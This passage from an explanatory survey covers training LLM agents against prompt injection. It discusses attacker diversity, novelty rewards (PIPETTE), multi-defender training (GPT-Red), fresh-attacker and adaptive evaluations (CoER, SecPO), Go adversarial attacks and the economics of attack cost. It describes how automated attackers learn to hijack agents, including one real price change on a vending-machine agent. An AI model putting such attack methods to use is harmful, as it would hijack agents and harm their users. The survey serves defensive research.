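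The two studies may be compatible, because they use different baselines. Liu and colleagues compare self-play with training against a fixed defender, while Tava compares each trained attacker with its untrained version. An attacker could lose variety in joint training and still lose much less than it would against a fixed defender. But *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), a follow-up study, found that updating the defender only delayed the loss of variety, and the setups it compared had converged by iteration 24. Joint training may therefore postpone the problem without solving it, and a long run probably needs some other source of variety.

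### More attacks but a weaker defender

Repetition would matter less if the defender still learned a lot from each additional attack. He et al. tested this by using RL-Hammer and PISmith to train attackers on 560 practice tasks against the original agent, which stayed frozen. The researchers saved every injection that worked.

PISmith looked clearly better than RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B. It broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained separate copies of the agent on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of the agent's own runs without attacks. They did the same with Llama-3.1-8B.

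He and colleagues tested the trained agents on 40 cases from AgentDojo, with three attack methods not used in training. One was a fixed set of injections. The other two were search programs that could rewrite an injection about 250 times per case. The table shows how many of the 40 cases the most successful method hijacked.

| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
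|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defender in three of the four setups, but only one of the four gaps is large. The other three are differences of one or two cases, which could easily be chance. PISmith's collection for Llama was also only slightly larger than RL-Hammer's (1,783 attacks compared with 1,671), so the last two rows provide little evidence about the effect of size.

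The low counts in the last row may partly reflect lost ability. After training by imitation, the Llama agents completed only 15% to 16% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%, and an agent that often fails to act is harder to hijack.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, calls this a small and tough test, because the researchers chose cases in which simple attacks had already worked on the undefended Qwen3-4B. The counts therefore aren't estimates of how often these agents would fail in general, but they show that a much larger collection of working attacks doesn't guarantee a stronger defender.

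### PIPETTE's reward for new techniques

He and colleagues suspect that PISmith's extra attacks mostly applied familiar techniques to more tasks. If so, rewarding the attacker for variety could help, though a simple reward can backfire. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) added a reward for attacks whose embeddings differed from a reference set. In one setup, this slightly lowered attack success on the kinds of task used in training and raised it on others. When the researchers added the reward to their best settings, training collapsed.

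PIPETTE rewards new techniques instead of new wording. Its attacker trains as follows:

1. When an injection works, a language model explains how it redirected the agent, leaving out the details of the task. An injection that combines several techniques gets several explanations.
2. The software embeds the explanations and derives 32 basic techniques from them.
3. When a later injection works, the software finds the basic techniques closest to it. Another language model grades from 1 to 5 how completely they account for the attack.
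4. The attacker earns a novelty reward, which is highest when the known techniques explain the least.
5. Every 25 training steps, the software rebuilds the list of basic techniques. It keeps the earlier explanations and adds those of new attacks that the old list explained poorly.

The second step uses a method called sparse dictionary learning. Let X hold the embedded explanations, D the basic techniques, and Γ how much of each technique goes into each explanation. The software looks for the D and Γ that minimize

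½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

The first term is the error from rebuilding the explanations from basic techniques. The second is a penalty of strength α that favours using only a few techniques for each explanation.

The novelty reward is

s × (1 − E)

where s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and E is the grade rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A working attack that the known techniques explain completely earns 0, and one that they hardly explain earns 1. Failed attacks earn nothing, however unusual they are. This matters because, as OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes, automated attackers that don't repeat known strategies often produce novel attacks that don't work.

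An attack doesn't have to be entirely new to earn the full reward. The grader divides it into components and counts the critical ones double. Suppose an attack has two critical components and one minor one, and the known techniques cover one critical component and the minor one. They cover three-fifths of the weight, which gives a grade of 2. The grader then subtracts a point because the known techniques don't cover the other critical component. The final grade is 1, which earns the attacker the full reward of 1.

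The novelty reward also gives the attacker something to learn when all its attacks work. Suppose all six attacks in a group succeed, but only one uses a new technique. All six get the same reward for success, so that reward can't favour any of them. PIPETTE scales each type of reward separately, subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the new attack has a novelty reward of 1 and the others 0, their scaled scores are about 2.24 and −0.45. PIPETTE then multiplies these by novelty's weight of 0.5, giving 1.12 and −0.22, so training favours the new technique.

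Keeping the earlier explanations prevents a form of cycling. If the list covered only recent attacks, the attacker could stop using a technique until it dropped off the list, then earn a novelty reward for returning to it. PIPETTE's list is in effect a pool of past techniques, although it is used to train the attacker, not the defender.

He and colleagues measured progress by building a list of techniques from each method's attacks and grading how well each list explained a separate family of injections, called ChatInject. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 with Qwen3-4B and 0.35 with Llama. PISmith's score stopped rising after about 50 training steps. PIPETTE scored higher, reaching about 0.60 with Qwen3-4B and 0.77 with Llama. But PIPETTE's reward came from the same grading method, and nobody has checked the grades against human judgement.

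The number of hijacked cases doesn't depend on that grader. He and colleagues trained agents on PIPETTE's attacks and repeated the 40-case test. With reinforcement learning, the worst-case counts were 8 hijacked cases for Qwen3-4B and 4 for Llama. In the other setup for each model, they were 1 and 2, respectively. Each count was the lowest in its setup.

Variety may not be the only reason for PIPETTE's results. PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, with 8,299 for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama, and its attacker had more practice. Over 250 training steps, it made 3,000 visits to tasks (12 per step), while each of the other methods made 1,000 (four per step). A fairer comparison would give each attacker the same amount of practice and train each defender on the same number of attacks.

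The full PIPETTE method also changes how the defender trains. The agent learns to check each tool result for instructions and each planned action against the user's request. After this training, the stronger search program hijacked 1 of the 40 cases for Llama, down from 7; 2 for Qwen3.6-27B, down from 28; and 4 for GPT-OSS-20B, down from 37. Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks after training, up from 62%. These results are good, but they reflect the combined effect of more varied attacks and better defender training. The search program also used a small, 4-billion-weight model to write its attacks, so a stronger model might hijack more cases.

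PIPETTE's attacker trains only against the original agent, so it can't learn from weaknesses that appear during the defender's training. In the invented game, attack 4 was the best only once the defender became a generalist. An attacker with a novelty reward might still find it early, because it works 20% of the time against the specialists and differs from the other attacks. But an attack that never works on the original agent would get no reward. He and colleagues leave further rounds to future work and warn that an attacker might beat the trained agent too rarely to learn.

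### GPT-Red trains against many defenders

Another way to get varied attacks is to vary the defenders. GPT-Red uses this approach, and Wallace and colleagues describe each iteration of its training in seven steps:

1. The software picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of the defenders.
2. It chooses where the attacker may insert text and sets the attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to leak a key. It also gives the attacker some limited information, for instance the user's last message.
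3. The attacker tries out drafts on the chosen defender, sees how it responds and submits a final attack. The software discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The software inserts the final attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting the attack and completing its task.
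7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that training against many defenders, especially ones highly robust to different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to search for each defender's weakness.

The trial runs in the third step are probably essential for keeping the attacks different. Suppose an attacker in the invented game faces the three specialists equally often but can't tell which one it is facing. Attacks 1, 2 and 3 each succeed 50% of the time on average, so it can do just as well with only one of them. If it can test the defender first, it can succeed 90% of the time, but it needs all three attacks to do so: attack 2 against specialist 1, attack 3 against specialist 2 and attack 1 against specialist 3. A developer who adds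 past defenders to a pool without letting the attacker probe them may get little extra variety in the attacks.

Wallace and colleagues tested for specialized attacks by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders. They then replayed the attacks that had worked on each defender against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to particular defenders.

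This is plausible, but failed transfer has other possible explanations. An attack that works half the time will often fail when replayed, even against the defender it was written for. Nine wordings of one technique could also fail to transfer if each model is sensitive to particular phrases. The experiment would be more convincing with repeated attempts against the original target, a count of distinct techniques, and the same test for an attacker trained against one defender.

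Training against many opponents has precedents outside language models. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) used a population of adversaries in robust reinforcement learning, where a model has to keep working while an adversary interferes. The paper cites policy-space response oracles and AlphaStar. GPT-Red reverses the roles, with one attacker facing a population of defenders.

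For the final run, Wallace and colleagues started the attacker from GPT-5.5 and trained it on the full range of tasks against a set of past models, up to and including GPT-5.5. They also mixed in ordinary training tasks so the attacker would keep skills such as following instructions. The run used about as much computing power as reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models.

The finished GPT-Red had some success attacking every model it had trained against. Wallace and colleagues also report that its attacks vary widely, even on the same task, but they base this on reading the attacks and don't publish a count of techniques. The earlier cross-play comparison of checkpoints doesn't show whether attacks vary, since an attacker could break every saved defender with the same technique.

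The paper is unclear about whether the defenders kept learning during the final run. The abstract, the description of the algorithm, and OpenAI's July 2026 announcement all refer to defenders trained simultaneously with GPT-Red, but the account of the final run mentions only past defender models. Both could be true if the run started from copies of past models and continued to train them.

Frozen past models form an opponent pool in the sense used here, and each keeps its own weaknesses throughout training. Defenders that keep learning give the attacker harder practice, but if they all train against the same attacker, they may become robust to the same attacks and lose the differences that made them useful.

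### Checking a pool for variety

Before adding more attacks to a pool, a developer can group the existing ones by technique. A language model can describe how each attack works, leaving out the details of the task, as in PIPETTE, and then sort the descriptions into groups. A person should read a sample from each group, because the model may put different techniques together or split one technique between two groups.

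The number of groups can be misleading if most attacks fall into one of them. A common way to correct for this is to calculate an effective number of techniques. If pᵢ is the share of attacks that use technique i, then

effective number = exp( −sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Suppose 910 of a pool's 1,000 attacks use one technique, and nine other techniques account for 10 attacks each. The effective number of techniques is about 1.65, whereas an even split would give 10.

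The developer can correct the imbalance by drawing a technique first and then an attack that uses it. In 1,000 draws, the defender would then see each technique about 100 times, instead of seeing one of them about 910 times. But it would also see each of the 10 texts for a rare technique about 10 times, so it might learn their wording. Having the attacker write new attacks with the rare techniques is better than repeating the same texts.

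Developers can also check for variety by testing whether attacks transfer between defenders, which doesn't depend on a language model's description of the attacks. A developer takes attacks that worked on each of several defenders and tries each one perhaps ten times against every defender, including its original target. An attack that works 80% of the time on its original target but 10% of the time on the others exploits something particular to that target. If nearly every attack works equally well on every defender, either the attacker relies on one broadly effective technique or the defenders are too similar to encourage variety. Reading the attacks should show which explanation is right.

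A developer can also count how many new techniques appear in each round of training. The count should include only working attacks, and the sample should be the same size each round, because a larger sample will usually contain more techniques even if the attacker hasn't changed. If a new technique makes up 1% of working attacks, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including it, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

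The count is most useful alongside the attack success rate. If new techniques stop appearing while the old ones still work, the attacker can keep succeeding without exploring, and a novelty reward or a more varied set of defenders may help. If new techniques stop appearing and the success rate also falls, the defender may have become robust or the attacker may be stuck. The developer can find out which by restarting an attacker from its original weights, as AlphaStar did with its exploiters, and training it against the current defender. If the new attacker soon finds techniques that the old one missed, the old one was stuck, and the new one is worth adding to the pool.

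## Testing the trained model against attacks outside its pool

Even a varied pool, such as one built with PIPETTE's reward for new techniques, contains only attacks that have already been found. People who attack a released model can use others, so a developer has to test the finished defender against attacks from outside the pool. For CoER's final defender, the attack success rate (ASR) per case is 0.2%, 5% or 14%, depending on which model attacks and how many attempts it gets.

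### Five tests, roughly from weakest to strongest

The developer first freezes the defender so that every test runs on the same model. The table lists five tests in a suggested order, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources.

| Test | What a success reveals | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay stored attacks | The defender has forgotten an attack, or never fully learned to stop it | The same trick may work in other words |
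| Give every past attacker several attempts and count any success | An old attacker can still adapt its methods to this defender | No past attacker may use the technique that works |
| Train a fresh attacker against the frozen defender | The finished defender has a weakness that training can find | The attacker may have got stuck |
| Use an attacker from another model family | The defence depends partly on the habits of the training attackers | The new attacker may simply be weak |
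| Use human red-teamers | People can think of an attack that the models missed | People have time for relatively few attempts |

The first two tests use only attackers from the pool, so they are good for detecting whether the defender has forgotten how to resist past attacks but poor at revealing new weaknesses. A fresh attacker is trained against the finished defender, either from scratch or by continuing to train an existing attacker. It can exploit weaknesses that appeared late in training, after the past attackers had stopped learning.

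Human testers are still useful even when an automated attacker succeeds more often. In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that this automated attacker found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, while people found one in 13%. But Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

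All five tests search for the best attack but may not find it, so the highest ASR that any tested attacker reaches is a lower bound on the worst case, apart from sampling noise and judge errors. In the invented game, a search that missed attack 4 would put the generalist's worst case at 30% instead of 80%.

A developer can check whether an attacker is stuck or weak by running it, with the same training budget, against an undefended model. If it fails there too, its failure against the trained defender is not evidence that the defender is robust.

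Once the developer trains on a test's attacks, those attacks become part of the pool, and the test no longer measures how the defender handles attacks outside it. The next version of the defender then needs a new test.

### How a low success rate grows over many attempts

The formula for repeated independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^K, can be reliably applied to an average ASR only if every test case is equally easy to attack, which is rarely true. The table shows three invented defenders, each with an average ASR of 1% per attempt. The last four columns give the share of cases in which at least one attempt works.

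| Where the 1% comes from | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each attempt has a 1% chance in every case | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Each attempt has a 10% chance in one case out of ten, and none in the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Every attempt works in one case out of 100, and none in the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A developer who made one attempt per case couldn't tell these defenders apart. Making ten attempts per case would start to separate them.

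The formula can also be wrong in the other direction, because some attackers are stronger than others. Both errors appear in the results for CoER. Zhang and colleagues gave each of four attackers saved from joint training two attempts at each of 1,187 cases. They counted a case as a success for the attackers if any attempt worked. The table compares CoER's final defender with one that had only imitated stronger models under fixed attacks. The last column applies the formula to the first attempt's success rate.

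| Defender | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | Formula's prediction for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation under fixed attacks | 15.00% | 18.45% | 21.31% | 23.00% | 73% |
| Full CoER | 0.25% | 1.26% | 3.12% | 4.97% | 2.0% |

For the first defender, the formula predicts more than three times the actual rate. The attackers succeeded in 273 cases, 178 of them at the first attempt, and most of the remaining cases resisted all eight attempts. Most of the defender's risk comes from a minority of weak cases, so repeated attempts add relatively few successes.

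For CoER, the formula predicts less than half the actual rate, probably because the first attempt was unusually weak. In three separate evaluations, the main test attacker succeeded in only one, three and four cases. The second attempt succeeded in 12 cases that the first had missed, so it may have come from a different saved attacker that works better on the final defender. The order of the attackers would show whether it did, but Zhang and colleagues haven't yet published it.

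The total for CoER was still rising at the end, but more slowly. Attempts 3 and 4 together added 22 cases, and attempts 5 to 8 together added another 22. The defender should be good at resisting these attackers, because the saved attackers helped produce the demonstrations it learned from.

### What a fresh attacker found in CoER

Zhang and colleagues also froze the final defender and continued training an attacker against it, starting from step 200 of the joint run. The attack success rate was 0.36% at the start, peaked at 0.59% at step 230, and was between 0.19% and 0.35% from step 240 to step 270.

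These rates exclude episodes in which the defender never reached a place where the attacker could insert text, whereas the eight-attempt test counts all 1,187 cases. The difference hardly matters at the peak, where seven successes and a rate of 0.59% imply about 1,180 episodes. The number of attempts matters much more, since the rate is 0.25% for one attempt and 4.97% for eight. The fresh attacker got one episode per case, so the fair comparison is with the one-attempt rate.

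The result is encouraging, but the attacker may have had too few successes to learn from. If it succeeded as rarely in training as it did in the test, a batch of 128 episodes (the size used in joint training) would have had only a 37% chance of containing any successes. Without one, the reward hardly distinguishes promising failed attacks from hopeless ones. A stronger test could train the attacker first against an earlier defender that it sometimes beats, and then against the final one.

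The attacker and defender also share a base model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker from a different model family could expose weaknesses that theirs missed. The attacks GPT-5.4 wrote for AgentLAB succeeded against the final defender 14.1% of the time, which suggests that their attacker did miss some weaknesses.

That figure isn't easily explained by GPT-5.4 being a stronger attacker. If it were much stronger than CoER's own attacker, it should also have done better against the untrained defender, but its ASR there was 37.4%, compared with 41.3% for CoER's attacker on the main test. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different tasks and attack procedures.

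CoER's attacker is also weak against some models that never trained with it. It succeeded in only 0.84% of cases against GPT-5.4. A very low attack success rate against this attacker is therefore not unusual for a well-defended model, and is weak evidence of how CoER would do against a better attacker.

### Is an unfamiliar attacker new or just stronger?

A defender can do badly against an outside attacker because the attacks are unfamiliar, which would suggest overfitting, or because the attacker is stronger in general. Testing the untrained model against both the pool attackers and the outside attacker helps to separate these explanations. The untrained model has not trained against either, so if it does worse against the outside attacker, that attacker must be stronger.

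*AdvSim2Real* makes this comparison using attacks from Kimi-K3, a frontier model that took no part in training. Kimi-K3 had the same instructions as the training attackers and the same limit of one injection per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the web agent completed.

| Agent | No attack | Training attackers | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.9% | 48.1% | 23.0% |
| Fully trained | 81.3% | 57.5% | 30.7% |
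| Gain from training | 6.4 points | 9.4 points | 7.7 points |

When Kimi-K3 replaced the training attackers, the untrained agent's score fell by 25.1 points and the trained agent's by 26.8. Because the drops are nearly equal, the trained agent probably did poorly mostly because Kimi-K3 is a stronger attacker. If the trained agent had overfit to the training attackers, its score would have fallen much further than the untrained agent's, but it kept about four-fifths of its gain over that agent.

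Kimi-K3's strength may come partly from trying to attack more often. It requested an injection in 95% to 98% of episodes, compared with 66.5% to 81% for the training attackers. The simulator didn't grant every request, and Kimi-K3's injections appeared on the page in only 72.3% to 80.9% of episodes. A rough estimate of the effect of requesting more often assumes that the untrained agent succeeds as often in episodes without a request as it does with no attacker, and that extra requests from the training attackers would do as much damage as their existing ones. Raising the training attackers' request rate to Kimi-K3's, using the midpoint of each range, would then lower the agent's completion rate from 48% to about 40%, which is roughly a third of the gap between the two kinds of attacker. Other differences, such as better timing or better injections, would have to explain the rest.

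It is much less clear that practice against attackers produced the trained agent's 7.7-point gain under Kimi-K3. The agent first trained on ordinary tasks without attacks, which raised its completion rate under the training attackers from 48.1% to 54.3%. The adversarial stage added only another 3.1 points. *AdvSim2Real* doesn't test the agent against Kimi-K3 between the two stages, so its results don't show how much of the 7.7 points came from greater skill at web tasks. The agent already completed 29.7% of tasks under Kimi-K3 after the first adversarial round, and two more rounds, with more old attacks in the history, added one point.

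The Kimi-K3 results also come from only two evaluation runs per agent. The standard error of the 7.7-point gain is about 3 points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Kimi-K3 adjusts to what happens during a task but never trains against the agent. An attacker trained against the agent might lower the completion rate further.

### Which tests of GPT-5.6 were independent of GPT-Red

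GPT-5.6 trained on prompt injections that GPT-Red wrote. Wallace and colleagues then tested it in several ways, but most of those tests also depended on GPT-Red.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Can the attacker adapt to GPT-5.6? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest half of a set of stored attacks | GPT-Red | No | GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% across this row and the next |
| Kinds of task left out of robustness training, including all agentic coding | Apparently GPT-Red | No | See above |
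| New attacks in a copy of the 2025 competition | GPT-Red | Yes, by testing drafts | ASR below 4% per attempt |
| Stored attacks from the 2025 competition | People | No | No attack succeeded |

In the first test, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This is a good way to check whether a defender can handle harder attacks than it trained on. The second test checks whether the defender's resistance carries over to new tasks. Neither test shows how well it would resist an attacker that works differently.

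The third test is stronger because GPT-Red can query GPT-5.6 and revise its attack. But GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 trained on its attacks, so GPT-Red was never trained on GPT-5.6's responses. A true fresh-attacker test would train GPT-Red further against the frozen GPT-5.6, and would probably find more successful attacks.

Only the human attacks are clearly independent of GPT-Red. But people wrote them during the competition, before GPT-5.6 came out, so they could not tailor them to that model. The perfect result is good evidence that reusing those attacks no longer works, but weak evidence of how the model would hold up against skilled people who can spend days attacking it.

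The results also depend heavily on the choice of attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, averaged over all attempts. On the hard held-out sets for indirect injection, it may fail on anywhere from a tenth to almost half of the attacks. Some of those failures may be errors in the tests, since Wallace and colleagues say that ambiguous cases and noisy scoring can keep any model below 100%.

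Even a 0.05% attack success rate could matter over many attempts. If every attempt independently had that chance, an attacker would have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once in 800 attempts. If nearly all the successful attacks came from a few weak scenarios, most scenarios would stay safe however often the attacker tried. The average alone can't show which case is closer to the truth.

### Adaptive attacks on published defences

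Developers have often reported near-perfect defences that failed soon afterwards. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had reported ASRs close to zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. These attacks raised the ASR above 90% for most of the defences.

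The original tests mostly used fixed attacks, or attackers that made little effort to get round the defence being tested. Testing against an opponent pool risks the same mistake. Replaying a large pool takes a lot of work and looks thorough, but the pool may contain no attacks suited to the finished defender.

A recent defence has done much better under this kind of test. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a defender against injections that a search program writes. For each training example, a language model proposes eight injections, the current defender responds to them, and a judge scores how closely each response follows the injection. The program keeps the best injection and repeats the process 30 times, for 240 attempts in all. The defender then learns to prefer its normal answer over one that obeys the injection.

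SecPO also changes the training objective. The usual method discourages the defender from moving too far from the undefended model's behaviour on the same input. When the input contains an injection, this works against the defence, because the undefended model tends to follow the injection. SecPO instead uses the undefended model's behaviour on the same input with the injection removed. The defender can then become safer on attacked inputs while keeping its useful behaviour on clean ones.

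The researchers ran the search only once, while training Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, entirely on the stored injections, which had been written against Llama. Training the larger model took 7 hours on 8 GPUs, while the Llama run, which included the search, took 18 hours on 16 GPUs of the same type.

The table compares this defender with the undefended model and with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier method that trains on simple, fixed injections. The first four rows use SEP, a set of instruction-following tasks, and the last two use the agent benchmark AgentDojo. Every figure is a per-case ASR.

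| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, fixed attacks | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| SEP, genetic search, 800 attempts | 100.0% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| SEP, tree search, 800 attempts | 100.0% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| SEP, fresh attacker, 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, genetic search, 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

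The two defences perform almost equally well against fixed attacks, but in the adaptive tests SecPO stops most attacks, while Meta-SecAlign gives very little protection against a persistent attacker. Much of this difference comes from training on stronger attacks, found by search, and some comes from the new objective. Chen and colleagues estimate that training on these attacks cut the adaptive attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and that the new objective cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

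The fresh attacker in the fourth row used PISmith, the reinforcement-learning method that He and colleagues also tested. Chen and colleagues trained a separate 4-billion-weight attacker for each defender. Each attacker made 15 attempts at each of 100 practice examples and repeated this ten times, for about 15,000 attempts in total. The attacker trained against Meta-SecAlign reached 94.0%, which shows that this training can produce a strong attacker. The 1.8% reached against SecPO is therefore evidence of SecPO's robustness.

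Yet the two search programs got past SecPO about seven times as often as the fresh attacker did. They had 800 attempts per case while the fresh attacker had ten, which probably explains part of the difference. A developer who had run only the fresh attacker would have seriously underestimated the risk, so it makes sense to run several kinds of attack and report the highest rate.

The 8.8% success rate on AgentDojo is seven cases out of 80, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 17%. A test with one attempt per case would probably have missed these successes. If all attempts were independent and equally strong, a success rate of 0.011% per attempt would produce 8.8% over 800 attempts.

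These tests are only partly independent of the training attacker. The tree and genetic searches differ from the search in training, but in all three, a language model proposes injections and refines them from feedback. Gemini models wrote the attacks both in training and in the AgentDojo search. Human testers, or a search run by a model from another family, would test whether the defender has learned to resist injections in general or mainly the kind Gemini tends to write.

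### Go programs that kept losing to new attackers

Go is a harder test of whether repeated adversarial training makes a model robust. The rules are fixed and every game has a clear winner, so the result doesn't depend on an unreliable judge, and the model can't refuse to respond. The best programs are also far stronger than any human player. Training against successive attackers should therefore work in Go if it works well anywhere.

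Earlier research had found that superhuman Go programs lose to odd strategies that a good human player could easily counter. The best known is the cyclic attack, in which the attacker gets the program to build a ring of stones. The program wrongly treats the ring as safe and doesn't defend it until it is too late.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three ways to defend Go programs against adversarial attacks. The first was training on positions that people had constructed to expose a known weakness. The second was repeated adversarial training, in which the researchers trained an attacker against the current program, trained the program to beat that attacker, and then repeated the process with a new one. The third was a different neural-network design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but new attackers trained against each finished program still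 beat it in most of their games.

Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the cyclic attack. The program had therefore faced the cyclic attack many times in training but still hadn't learned a general defence against it. It seems to have learned to recognise particular versions, much as a language model might learn the wording of a stored injection but miss the trick behind it. Testing the program against the old attackers would not have revealed this, because it could beat them.

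The Go result doesn't carry over directly to language models. An attacker in Go can play huge numbers of practice games against a frozen copy of the program, while people who attack a commercial chatbot usually have limited access to it. A Go program can also lose through one serious misjudgement in a long sequence of moves, while a language model can sometimes stop an attack with a simple rule, such as ignoring every instruction in a web page.

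The Go result is strong evidence that beating past attackers does not prove general robustness. A new attacker found the problem each time, so a developer who can run only one demanding test should probably test against a new attacker.

### Is it enough to make attacks more expensive?

One reply to these failures is that training against a pool doesn't have to stop every attack, since few security measures do. If a successful attack takes more effort or money than it is worth, most attackers will give up or choose an easier target.

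Suppose an attacker spends c on each attempt, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The attacker then spends c/p per success on average. Cutting the attack success rate per attempt from 1% to 0.05% raises the average number of attempts per success from 100 to 2,000, so the attacker must spend 20 times as much. By this measure, a method can be very valuable even if it never brings the success rate to zero.

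The argument is stronger when failed attempts carry a risk. Suppose the developer detects a fraction d of failed attempts and immediately bans the attacker. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being banned is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If d is 5%, this chance is about 17% when p is 1%, and about 1% when p is 0.05%. If d is zero, a patient attacker eventually succeeds at either value of p. Training and monitoring therefore work much better together than either does alone. The GPT-5.6 tests described above leave out most such protections, so real attacks could be harder than the results suggest.

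The argument is weaker in three common situations:

- **The attacker can practise elsewhere.** GPT-Red tried out attacks on a simulated copy of an office vending-machine agent, then used what it had learned to change a price on the real one. Failed attempts on a copy are cheap and can't lead to a ban. Anyone can do this with an open model.
- **One attempt reaches many targets.** An injection on a popular web page costs nothing extra each time an agent reads it. If 100,000 agents read it and each has a 0.05% chance of obeying, about 50 will obey on average.
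- **A successful attack is easy to copy.** The first attacker may need thousands of attempts, but everyone who reads about the result needs only one.

The last problem is worst for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. OpenAI says in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that it used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for them automatically, in addition to tests by expert humans and outside groups. The company also plans to keep searching after release, and to reproduce, fix and retest any jailbreaks that people report.

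That kind of follow-up strengthens the cost argument, because an attack that works for only a few days is less useful to the people who copy it. It also makes an opponent pool useful after release. The developer can store each reported attack, have the current attacker write variations on it, and check that later versions of the defender still resist them all.

The benefit of raising an attacker's costs also depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. For an agent that handles small purchases, making fraud 20 times as expensive may be enough, because the developer can refund the few remaining losses. For a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, one success could be a disaster, and a determined group might pay for 2,000 attempts. A low average ASR isn't enough for such a model, so the developer needs protections that still work after the model has failed.
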